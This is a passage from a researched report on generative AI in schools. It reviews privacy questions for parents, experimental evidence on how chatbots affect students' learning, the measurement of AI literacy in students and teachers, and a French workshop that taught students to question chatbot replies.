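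But the reply applies only to people who enter the data themselves. Daniel never opened a chatbot, and his parents may never learn that his teacher did. A student also can't withhold records that the school has already connected to a tool. AI literacy lessons can reasonably cover what users enter, but contracts, default settings and security are the responsibility of the companies, schools and oversight authorities that can change them. Schools also have more bargaining power together, as Utah's education board showed by negotiating privacy agreements for its schools.

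The most useful thing a parent can do before signing the consent form is to ask the school a few questions. Is this an education account, and which companies will receive what my child types? Can any of them use it to train AI models? Who at the school can read the conversations, and when will the last copy be deleted? If the school can't answer, that is good reason for the parent to wait and for the school to find out before it gives the tool to other children.

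## What experiments show about learning with AI help

Parents have to judge whether their child will learn more or less with a chatbot. Homework is a poor guide, because better work doesn't always mean more learning. If a student has learned from writing an essay on why the Roman Republic fell, they can explain the reasons the next day without the laptop.

Experiments can test whether AI helps students learn or only improves their work while they use it. One group practises with AI and another without it, and then everyone takes the same test without AI. The practice scores measure how well students do with help, and the test scores measure what they can do alone.

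Good experiments are still rare. In a November 2026 Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the newer ones studied university students, and many lasted a single session.

### The Turkish maths trial

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports on nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, from ninth to eleventh grade.

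Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths. The teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards grades, so students had a reason to try.

The groups differed only in how they practiced. The control classes used their textbooks and notes. The other classes got laptops with one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave the answer when a student asked. "GPT Tutor" had hidden instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

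The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Converted to a scale of 100, they come to:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

With GPT Base, students scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam, a loss of about five points out of 100. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its safeguards prevented the loss on the exam, but its students did not score measurably higher there than those who had used only books.

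GPT Base was also right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. Its errors of reasoning, by far the most common type, do not seem to explain why the GPT Base group fell behind on the exam, since the group did not fall further behind on problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong in this way. The students' messages suggest that copying was the main cause. Those with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried a solution themselves.

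GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. A current chatbot would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so students would probably get higher practice scores with it than the GPT Base group did. But if copying caused the drop in exam scores, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't prevent it, because students can copy correct answers as easily as wrong ones.

Companies have also added tutoring modes to ordinary chatbots, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. Like GPT Tutor, these modes guide students with questions, but a student at home has no teacher's notes to add and can leave the mode switched off. The trial can't show how much the missing notes matter, because GPT Tutor combined hints with teachers' notes.

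### The Harvard physics trial

In a physics course at Harvard, an AI tutor did much better than an active learning class, where students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback. Kestin, Miller and colleagues built the tutor for the course and described the trial in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024); *Scientific Reports* published the trial in 2025. The 194 undergraduates had two lessons in consecutive weeks, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Each student took one lesson with the AI tutor and the other in the active learning class, in random order.

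*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students learned about twice as much with an AI tutor, as measured by a test right after the lesson. The website Live in the Future reports that they took the test without the AI and that the AI lesson took 49 minutes, compared with 60 in class. But the site wrongly describes the students as split into two fixed groups, so it isn't a strong source on how the test worked.

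The tutor had a lot of expert help. Kestin gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, and students worked through the same activities in both versions of the lesson. Harvard University (2024) reports that the researchers saw the tutor's advantage in introducing students to difficult material, which could leave more class time for advanced problems and group work.

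The trial therefore compared two carefully designed ways to teach a lesson. It is good evidence that students can learn new material from AI, but it didn't test what happens when they take homework to an ordinary chatbot. It also covered only two lessons and tested students immediately, so it can't show how much they remembered at the end of term.

### School trials in 2026

Gains in ordinary schools have mostly been smaller. Researchers usually report them in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a gain of 0.3 to about the 62nd.

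Oreopoulos and Low ran one of the longest trials, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths already had daily extra-help sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. Students in the other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching and practice software.

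The students with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year on the district's regular maths test, which is separate from the tutor. The estimated gain was 0.14 for a student who took part for the whole second year. These gains are similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, so the practice itself may explain most of them.

Students also conversed little with the tutor. In the second year, 96% of them messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes the same problem with a reading tutor. Researchers wanted two 30-minute sessions a week, but most students wouldn't use it.

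Google and Fab AI found a larger gain in a trial in Sierra Leone, which Walker and colleagues summarise. The trial covered 1,423 seventh- and eighth-graders and lasted eight weeks. Some teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons, while others taught as usual. In the lessons with AI, teachers set the goals, pairs of students worked from prepared prompts, and the class discussed the results. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, and students who were already strong gained more. Google makes the tool, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the trial. It is unclear from the review's summary whether students took the final test without AI.

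*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a seven-week trial, also involving Google, with 165 pupils in five UK schools. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after help from the AI tutor, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The result applies only to AI tutoring that human tutors supervise.

In a five-month trial in Taiwan, 770 high school students learned the programming language Python with the same AI tutor. For one group, the software chose each exercise based on how the student had been working. The other group got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. On a certification exam taken without AI at the end, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The trial shows a benefit from better-chosen exercises, but it doesn't show whether the tutor helped, because both groups had it.

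### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading, or leaving some of the thinking to a tool, is often sensible. A student who has worked out the argument of a history essay loses little by letting AI fix the commas, unless the teacher set the essay to practise punctuation. Offloading becomes a problem when the tool does the work the student was supposed to learn from.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for signs of this in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American maths practice site. Text problems are easier to enter into a chatbot than problems with interactive graphs. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on text problems than on graph problems. On later supervised questions, their odds of a correct answer on text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. At that rate, a student who would otherwise get 80% right would get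 75%. The records don't show who used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason for both changes.

The effect can last for weeks. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), which Walker and colleagues include, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation on AI. Those with ChatGPT worked on it for an average of 3.2 hours, and those without it for 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had worked without ChatGPT scored higher. The extra hours may explain part of the difference, but saving time is a main reason students use the tool.

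Students can also use a chatbot to understand a subject and still do their own writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The AI group scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

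### Why students misjudge what they have learned

Students can't rely on their own sense of how much they have learned from AI. In the Turkish trial, the GPT Base group did worse on the exam than the control group but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. The GPT Tutor group did no better than the control group but thought they had done significantly better. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

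Walker and colleagues report that Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England. The pupils studied two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

One likely reason is that a clear explanation is easy to follow, and following it feels much like being able to produce it. A student who reads a chatbot's account of the Roman Republic may recognise all the points and still be unable to list them an hour later. Struggling with a page of notes, by contrast, can feel like failing even when the student is learning.

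Students can also enjoy a tool and learn more from it, though. In a small trial by Heldreth and colleagues (2026), also in the Stanford review, 58 American high school students studied neuroscience with either an interactive AI tool or a digital textbook. Those with the AI tool enjoyed it more and scored higher, both immediately and several days later. So a student who likes a tool still needs a test to find out whether it helps them learn.

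### Where the results disagree

The tool's design matters, but withholding answers isn't always better. In a trial by Cao and colleagues (2026), American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Those who immediately received the answer and an explanation scored higher on the final test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues point out that GPT Tutor had teachers' guidance on each problem, whereas Cao's chatbots wrote their own hints. Another difference may be that Cao's students got feedback on work they had submitted, while the Turkish students could ask GPT Base for the answer before trying the problem.

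Teachers may matter even more, and two large university trials support this, though not conclusively. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied maths, statistics and data analysis. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions and role-plays with simulated clients. Over three semesters and 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, but at the class level the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51.

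The University of Maryland got the opposite result with its own assistant. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports that, among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and students' activity in the online course system by 0.90. Students who were the first in their family to attend university appeared to lose more.

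Li and colleagues attribute their better result to instructors, who know their students and can adjust a tool during the course. This is plausible, but no trial randomly assigned who would design the tool. The trials also differed in subject and in the outcome they measured, since final grades can include coursework as well as exams. A trial that gave some instructors a ready-made tool and let others build their own would be a better test.

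Evidence from schools gives the idea some support. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona could use. Teachers chose the problems. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is high for educational software. These students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but they may have been more motivated.

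Teachers can also offload too much to AI. In another trial in the Stanford review, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to some of 193 Turkish teachers for a semester. The teachers mostly used it to produce teaching materials and changed little in them. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Test scores didn't change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had been less effective to begin with.

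Evidence on how prior knowledge affects learning with AI is inconsistent. Beginners gained most from the better-chosen exercises in Taiwan, while stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone. In a trial by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), unrestricted ChatGPT widened the gap between university students who knew some programming and those who knew little. Anand and Idan (2026) found that prior knowledge made no difference to how much engineering undergraduates learned with ChatGPT over three days. Students who were better at prompting and checking answers did learn more, which suggests that AI literacy can help people learn, though those students may also have differed in other ways.

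The effect of age is hard to isolate because trials with younger students usually involve different subjects and tools from trials with older ones. A fourteen-year-old may find it harder than an undergraduate to resist asking the AI for the answer, but these trials don't test that directly.

The length of a study could also affect its result, since a tool's novelty may wear off or a bad habit may take months to show. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis that combined many university studies, found no significant differences by length, type of task or model version. These factors may still matter, because the combined studies differed in many other ways. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether gains from AI last over the long term.

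### Which study habits have been tested

Experiments give less support than one might expect to the reasonable advice, common among teachers and parents, that students should try a problem before asking AI. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 German university students 25 minutes to study economics. Students who had to wait ten minutes for the chatbot learned less than those who had it from the start, though both groups learned more than students with only a textbook. Singh and colleagues (2026) had graduate students write hints for fixing faulty programs. Those who had to write their own hint before seeing the AI's did no better on the final test.

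Both trials gave older students a set task, so the researchers couldn't see whether a student would hand a whole evening's homework over to the AI. Trying a problem before asking the AI still helps a fourteen-year-old at home, because the attempt shows where the difficulty is and lets the student ask a more precise question.

| Habit | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Try the task before asking AI | No benefit in two university trials, and a disadvantage in one of them | Tested, not supported so far |
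| Ask for hints instead of answers | Prevented harm in the Turkish trial; did worse than immediate explanations in Cao's | Tested, mixed |
| Ask for explanations, but write the essay yourself | Gains lasted longer in Contractor and Reyes, but students chose how to use AI | Partly tested |
| Take your own notes while using a chatbot | Better understanding and memory than with the chatbot alone, in English schools | Tested, supported by one trial |
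| Practise until you get several answers right in a row | With an AI tutor, helped on one practised question but not on the wider test | Tested, weak support |
| Test yourself later without AI | Follows from the gap between practice and exam scores | Inferred |

The note-taking result is the most useful for school students because it comes from their age group and taking notes is free. The chatbot in that trial ran on GPT-3.5, which is very old, but students using a better model still have a reason to take notes, because doing so makes them decide what matters and put it in their own words.

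The evidence for practising until several answers are right comes from a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) with almost 7,000 American middle schoolers. Adding an AI tutor to a maths practice site slowed students down and brought no overall gain on a later test. The tutor helped only when students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, and even then the gain was limited to one question they had practised. Getting one answer right after three hints is little evidence that a student could do it alone.

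The recommendation to self-test is an inference, since none of these trials compared students who did it with students who didn't. But researchers use the same check, and it addresses students' tendency to overestimate what they have learned. The day after working on the Roman essay, the student can write down from memory, without the chatbot, why the Republic fell. If only one cause comes to mind, the student knows less than the essay suggests. In maths, the student can solve a new problem of the same type, because repeating the old one may only show that they remember the answer.

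Parents can help without understanding the chatbot. They can ask their child to explain the homework without looking at the screen, and if the child can't, suggest going back to the part they couldn't explain. A teacher can check a whole class by giving a short paper test a week after an AI lesson, and ideally giving the same test to a class that covered the topic without AI.

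## What tests and observation show that users know

Students who learn with AI often misjudge how much they have learned, and teachers often misjudge how much they know about AI. So a school can't rely on asking staff and students whether they are ready for an AI tool. It can test them or watch them use the tool, but both methods have weaknesses.

### Three ways to measure AI literacy

Most studies of teachers rely on self-report questionnaires, which take a few minutes to complete and can be given to thousands of people. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ask teachers to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they can tell AI devices from other devices.

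*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents an objective test, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper as finding a link between screen time and short attention spans in children. The test-taker must choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, compare the summary with the paper, or get a second summary from another AI tool. Only comparing it with the paper is correct. The question is good because two of the wrong options look like checking. But choosing the right answer takes a second, while finding and reading the paper could take an hour, so someone who knows the answer may still not check the paper.

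In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) observed 63 French school students using ChatGPT to solve science problems. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt. The student marked the prompt as good or bad, asked ChatGPT a question, rated the reply and then explained the science in their own words.

### Teachers who overrate or underrate themselves

Zhang and colleagues gave the same teachers a self-report questionnaire and an objective test, both built on the four dimensions of Ng and colleagues. They sent the survey to more than 2,000 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan in February 2025, and 288 completed both parts. They then removed weak questions, leaving 18 test questions and 13 self-ratings.

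Teachers' self-ratings barely matched their test scores. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that self-ratings predict scores perfectly. Even the highest correlation means that self-ratings account for only about 6% of the differences in test scores. Teachers who thought they were good at evaluating AI did hardly any better on the questions about evaluating what it can do, with a correlation of 0.10. Random error in short scales lowers correlations, but allowing for it would raise the highest figure only to about 0.3.

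Zhang and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort the teachers into six groups by their patterns of ratings and scores. Two groups were close to average on both measures, and the table combines them.

| Self-rating | Test score | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lower than the rating suggests | 43 |
| Low | Near average | 59 |
| Moderately high | Moderately high | 40 |
| Average | Fairly high | 47 |
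| Near average | Near average | 99 |

"High" and "low" here compare each teacher with the others in the study. A teacher counted as overrating themselves may still know a good deal, and an average teacher may know too little to use a marking tool safely. Even so, a head who asks for confident volunteers to try a new AI tool could easily choose some of the 43 and overlook some of the 59.

The paper contradicts itself about which teachers overrate themselves. According to its results, overrating appeared only among the 186 teachers who had already learned about AI literacy, 75 of whom rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. Among the 102 who had not, 39 had high ratings and high scores, 33 had average ratings and slightly lower scores, and 30 were low on both. Yet the discussion describes overrating as milder among teachers who had learned about AI literacy than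 among those who had not. The results are more reliable because they give the numbers for each group.

The results don't show that training makes teachers overconfident. The training wasn't assigned at random, and teachers who were already confident may have been more likely to sign up. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its percentages for all 358 people who returned the survey imply that about 144 had earlier AI literacy learning, but its count for the 288 people included in the analysis is 186. The comparison between trained and untrained teachers is therefore much less reliable than the main finding, which doesn't depend on it.

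### What the Generative AI Literacy Test measures

Jin and colleagues wrote 25 multiple-choice questions with four options each and tried them on 200 university and college students. They dropped five questions that didn't separate strong students from weak ones, then gave the remaining 20 to another 355 students. The test's reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently the questions rank the same people, was 0.80. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum.

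In the first trial, more students knew what to do with an AI answer than knew how a model produces one. On the question about the research summary, 72% chose to check the original paper. Only 27% knew that a language model generates text by predicting the next word, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

Jin and colleagues also examined whether the test predicts how well people work with AI. They asked 83 students in medicine, nursing and other health subjects to interpret charts about a hospital exercise, first alone and then with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Students with higher test scores did better with the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their skill at reading charts and how well they had done alone. Students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skills didn't predict how well they did with the chatbot. These results are a good reason to prefer a test to self-report,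 but the study was small, and an effect this large would turn up by chance about one time in 25.

Some of the questions are a poor fit for schools. Zhang and colleagues object to those on tokens and on retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents for a model to use in its answer. A teacher can use AI sensibly without knowing either term, so a low score may only show that they don't know the jargon.

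The test's answers can also become outdated. One question asks whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately in real time. The intended answer is "true", because the model's training data stop at a certain date. But many chatbots now search the web, so a student who understands current tools could lose the point.

### Ten questions for Chinese vocational students

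The largest study of AI literacy among students used a shortened version of this test. In *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy*, Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,379,546 students and 156,125 teachers at 1,007 Chinese vocational schools and colleges. The students answered ten questions in spring 2025, and administrators reported how well their schools had prepared for AI, for example with equipment, data systems and rules on ethics.

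Chinese students averaged 3.0 out of 10, while guessing alone would give 2.5. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), which used the full test, corrected its scores for guessing. The usual correction for four-option questions subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, which would reduce the Chinese average to about 0.7.

Schools made little difference to scores, accounting for only 1.2% of the variation. The rest was between students at the same school. Students at schools that were one standard deviation better prepared scored about a fiftieth of a question higher. With more than two million students, this difference is statistically significant, but it is too small for a teacher to notice.

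Guan and colleagues conclude that teachers' capability is the main link between a school's preparation and its students' AI literacy, but their questionnaire doesn't support this well. It measures "perceived AI capability" with four statements. Three are about whether teachers believe that AI can do things such as hold a conversation or produce work of human quality, and the fourth is about whether using AI makes it easier to win teaching competitions. None is about whether the teacher can plan or teach a lesson with AI. The association was even smaller than the one for schools, at about a hundredth of a question, and a survey taken at one time can't show what caused it.

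The short test also has problems. Guan and colleagues report a reliability of 0.63, about what halving a test with a reliability of 0.80 would produce. At that level, a student who scored 3 could easily have a true score anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, a range that includes most of the students in the study.

The real reliability may be much lower, because the published figures are inconsistent. The usual formula for reliability compares how much total scores vary with how much they would vary if the answers to different questions were unrelated. Scores averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.24, and the share of students who got each question right ranged from 8% to 67%. With those figures, the formula gives at most about 0.12. The figures may conflict because they describe different sets of students, since the passage on question quality mentions 1.8 million students instead of 2.4 million.

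Two of the questions look faulty. Only 8.2% of students got the second question on the test right, far fewer than would by guessing. In the published list, that question asks which task generative AI does accurately, and the answer is writing human-like text. About 90% of the students in Jin's trial got the same question right. Either something in the Chinese version led students to a wrong option, or there was a mistake in the scoring or numbering. Another question asks how students should treat information from a language model when they do an assignment. Verifying it with other reliable sources and cross-checking it against several credible references are separate options, and only one is marked correct even though both are good advice.

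A ten-question test can be useful for comparing the averages of large groups, because random errors mostly cancel out. It can't show whether a particular student is ready to use a chatbot, or whether a class is weaker on ethics than on checking. Testing more students doesn't make up for a faulty question, because every student gets the same one. The low average is a reason to test vocational students again with better questions, but it would be rash to conclude that they know almost nothing.

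### Watching students use ChatGPT

The French students in Abdelghani's study were 14 or 15. Each had an hour to work on six science problems and could ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked. Some of the suggested prompts were clear and gave the necessary context, while others were vague. Researchers later judged whether each reply explained the science or only gave isolated or general information.

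The students could hardly tell good prompts from poor ones. Their average performance was equivalent to being right about 54% of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing. Students still used 76% of the prompts they had marked as poor. Good prompts produced a useful explanation 84% of the time, compared with 31% for poor prompts and 39% for questions the students wrote themselves.

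The students weren't much better at judging the replies. They gave 71% of the weak replies one of the top two ratings on a three-point scale, compared with 76% of the good replies. Abdelghani and colleagues describe both ratings as meaning that the reply was clear and useful. But the middle one meant that the information was general or incomplete, so some of these students had noticed that something was missing.

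The students rarely acted on what they noticed. Across 378 attempts at a problem, they asked only 22 follow-up questions, so at least 94% of the attempts ended with ChatGPT's first reply. Of the 63 students, 49 asked no follow-up questions at all. The students gave a correct and clear explanation for 51% of the problems, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve all of them.

Students who felt more positive about AI were worse at judging prompts, and those who felt more confident about the subject beforehand were worse at judging replies. Students who were more sceptical about AI's fairness or usefulness asked more follow-up questions. These are only correlations in a small group, but they suggest that teachers shouldn't assume the keenest users need the least help.

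The study has several limits. It used ChatGPT 3.5, and a current model would probably give a better reply to a vague prompt. Students had about ten minutes per problem and weren't graded, which left them little time or reason to ask again. No group worked without ChatGPT, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot helped. The weak replies were shallow rather than false, so the results don't show how often these students would catch an invented fact.

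A teacher could use part of the method in an ordinary lesson. Before asking the chatbot anything, students write down what they need to find out, and after the first reply they write down what it left out. This gives them a reason to ask a second question, which most of the French students never did.

### Why people who know less may be keener on AI

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). In their four small polls, between 64% and 74% of people predicted the opposite.

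In the study closest to a school setting, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI. They then read a sample of ChatGPT's writing and rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a report on the start of the First World War and a poem about Venice. The scale ran from 1, not using it at all, to 5, handing in its work unchanged. Students who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, and those with ten fewer right answers gave ratings about half a point higher on average.

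Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. A person who doesn't know how a model works may feel awe when it writes a love poem, because the task seems to need human feelings. Someone who knows about training data and prediction is less impressed. In a study of 1,006 American adults, those with lower scores found AI more magical, which statistically accounted for part of their greater preference for it. But in another study, people who knew more were keener to use AI for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

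In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on AI knowledge were slightly more interested in using AI, even though they thought it was less capable and feared its effects on humanity more.

None of this shows that AI literacy lessons would make students less keen on AI. The researchers measured what people already knew and didn't teach anyone, so another difference between the groups could explain the link. One of the seven studies compares 27 countries, but it measures a country's AI literacy largely by its number of AI specialists and their activity online, which is a poor measure of what the average citizen knows.

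The finding is also less certain for chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed Tully's survey of 401 adults, which asked how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The overall link held up, but it came mainly from less common tools, such as image generators and health apps. People who knew less did not clearly use writing assistants such as ChatGPT more after adjusting for age, income and a few other differences, although a link appeared with the controls that Tully and colleagues had used. Because Inouzhe Valdes used the same data, the reanalysis can't show whether a new group of people would behave the same way.

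The undergraduates' answers remain the most relevant evidence for teachers, although they describe stated intentions rather than behavior. A teacher whose class is enthusiastic about a chatbot still has to find out whether the students understand it.

### What PISA 2029 will test

The OECD plans to test AI literacy on a much larger scale. Its PISA tests cover reading, mathematics and science, and since 2012 each round has also included an "innovative domain", according to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*. In 2029 that domain will be Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the round, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part.

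The PISA 2029 test of media and AI literacy will cover how well fifteen-year-olds evaluate media content, whether they use AI ethically, and how they make decisions when they get information online. Students will work in simulated environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. The first draft of the framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), is public, but details may change before 2029.

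A simulation could avoid some of the problems of both quizzes and classroom observation. An imitation chatbot can give every student the same false answer, and the computer can record whether they check it, ask again or copy it. In Abdelghani's study, by contrast, each student got different replies.

Students taking the PISA test of media and AI literacy will know they are being tested, so they may check more carefully than they would at home. PISA also tests only a sample of students in each country, so parents and teachers can't use its results to judge how well a particular child uses AI. And because the test combines media literacy with AI literacy, a country's overall score could hide a weakness in one. Critics object more broadly that an international test can make AI literacy a priority before schools and the public have agreed on what it is and whether they need it.

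### Missing questions about parents and data

None of these tests was designed for parents. Jin and colleagues developed theirs with students, Zhang and colleagues with teachers, and Tully and colleagues tested undergraduates and adults in general. Many of those adults presumably had children, but knowing what a language model is doesn't mean a parent can judge a consent form. A useful test would have parents identify which of two sign-up pages belongs to an education account, or judge from a child's homework chat whether the child or the AI did the thinking.

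The tests also barely cover data handling. Only one of the 20 questions in the Generative AI Literacy Test and one of the ten in the Chinese version are about privacy. The question is whether sending personal information to an online AI tool raises few privacy concerns. The correct answer is "false", because the tool may reveal private information in its output. About 60% of the students in Jin's first trial got this right.

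That answer covers only one of the risks. A student could choose it without knowing that a company may keep deleted chats, that staff may read chats or that a school account has different terms. The answer could also mislead students into thinking that every tool trains on whatever they type. Tully and colleagues told the undergraduates that the test covered data privacy as well as AI, but they report only a total score, so we can't tell what the students knew about privacy.

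Abdelghani's team watched for personal information in the students' prompts and was ready to block it, but never had to. This is weak evidence that the students were careful, because the researchers had told them the rules beforehand and students have little reason to mention a friend's illness or a home address when working on a science problem.

A better test would ask people to write a prompt. A teacher could be given the notes and the psychologist's assessment on Daniel, the pupil with epilepsy, and asked to write a prompt for help with his report. The examiner would check whether the teacher left out the details that identify him and chose an account the school had approved. Students could do the same with a personal essay that mentions a classmate. This test would take longer to mark than a multiple-choice question, but it would show what people actually send to an AI tool.

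## What trials of teaching AI literacy have achieved

When Abdelghani's team watched French students use ChatGPT, most never asked it a follow-up question. The same research group later tested a workshop that got students of about the same age to ask more follow-up questions. This trial is one of the few to measure what students do with a chatbot after a lesson. Many others rely on a quiz or questionnaire at the end of the course.

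### A two-hour workshop in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at one French middle school. Some classes attended the workshop and others didn't. Two days later, both groups solved science problems with the help of a chatbot.

The workshop began by explaining how a language model produces text, why its answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why students shouldn't trust an answer just because it reads well. The class then discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Next, small groups of students each received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer fell short, they improved the prompt or asked another question. The practice didn't include the science problems from the later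 test, so students had to apply the method to new material on the test. The slides and the facilitator's script are free online, in French.

The test followed the method of Abdelghani's earlier study. Students had 90 minutes to solve six problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts included the necessary details and three left out something important, but the students didn't know this. For each problem, they could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the reply and could ask a follow-up question before writing their answer.

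| Measure | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was in how often students asked follow-up questions. After accepting a poor prompt, trained students did so about twice as often as untrained students. Trained students who did this more often also wrote better answers, but there was no such link among untrained students, perhaps because their questions were less useful. Clerc and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't collect the conversations, to protect the students' privacy.

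The workshop also seems to have made students better at rewriting prompts. When untrained students replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points lower out of 20 than when they accepted it. Trained students' answers scored no lower when they replaced the prompt. Telling students to always write their own prompts could therefore do harm if nobody shows them what a prompt needs to contain.

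It is less certain that the workshop helped students recognise poor prompts, because it might only have made them more reluctant to accept any suggestion. Acceptance fell by 15 percentage points for poor prompts and by 5 for good ones, which suggests that students became more selective, but the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly made students more likely to act when they noticed a problem, which fits the large rise in follow-up questions.

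The gain in scores was small. A randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen student from the other group about six times in ten. Both groups averaged only a little over half marks, even with a chatbot to help them.

### How far to trust the French result

The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so this was a quasi-experiment. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody measured whether one was better at science. The analysis allowed for each student answering several problems, but not for classmates sharing teachers and lessons. The results are therefore probably less certain than the published statistics suggest.

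Absences may also have skewed the results. The study began with 162 students, but 19 didn't complete all six problems and another 27 missed the test because of scheduling problems at the end of the school year. All 27 were in the trained group and had attended the workshop. If they were less interested or less able than their classmates, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

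The test took place only two days after the workshop, in one school and one subject. Students were not tested without the chatbot, so the higher scores show that they worked better with AI, but they may not have learned any more science. The suggested prompts were also artificial, since students usually write their own at home. Judging a reply and deciding whether to ask again are closer to what they do with homework.

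Clerc and colleagues' workshop didn't try to teach students when to avoid AI, how to recognise sycophancy or how to check facts against outside sources, which are all important parts of AI literacy. After such a workshop, the student with the Roman essay might ask better questions about the Republic but still not look up the two book titles.

### A four-minute text in Estonia

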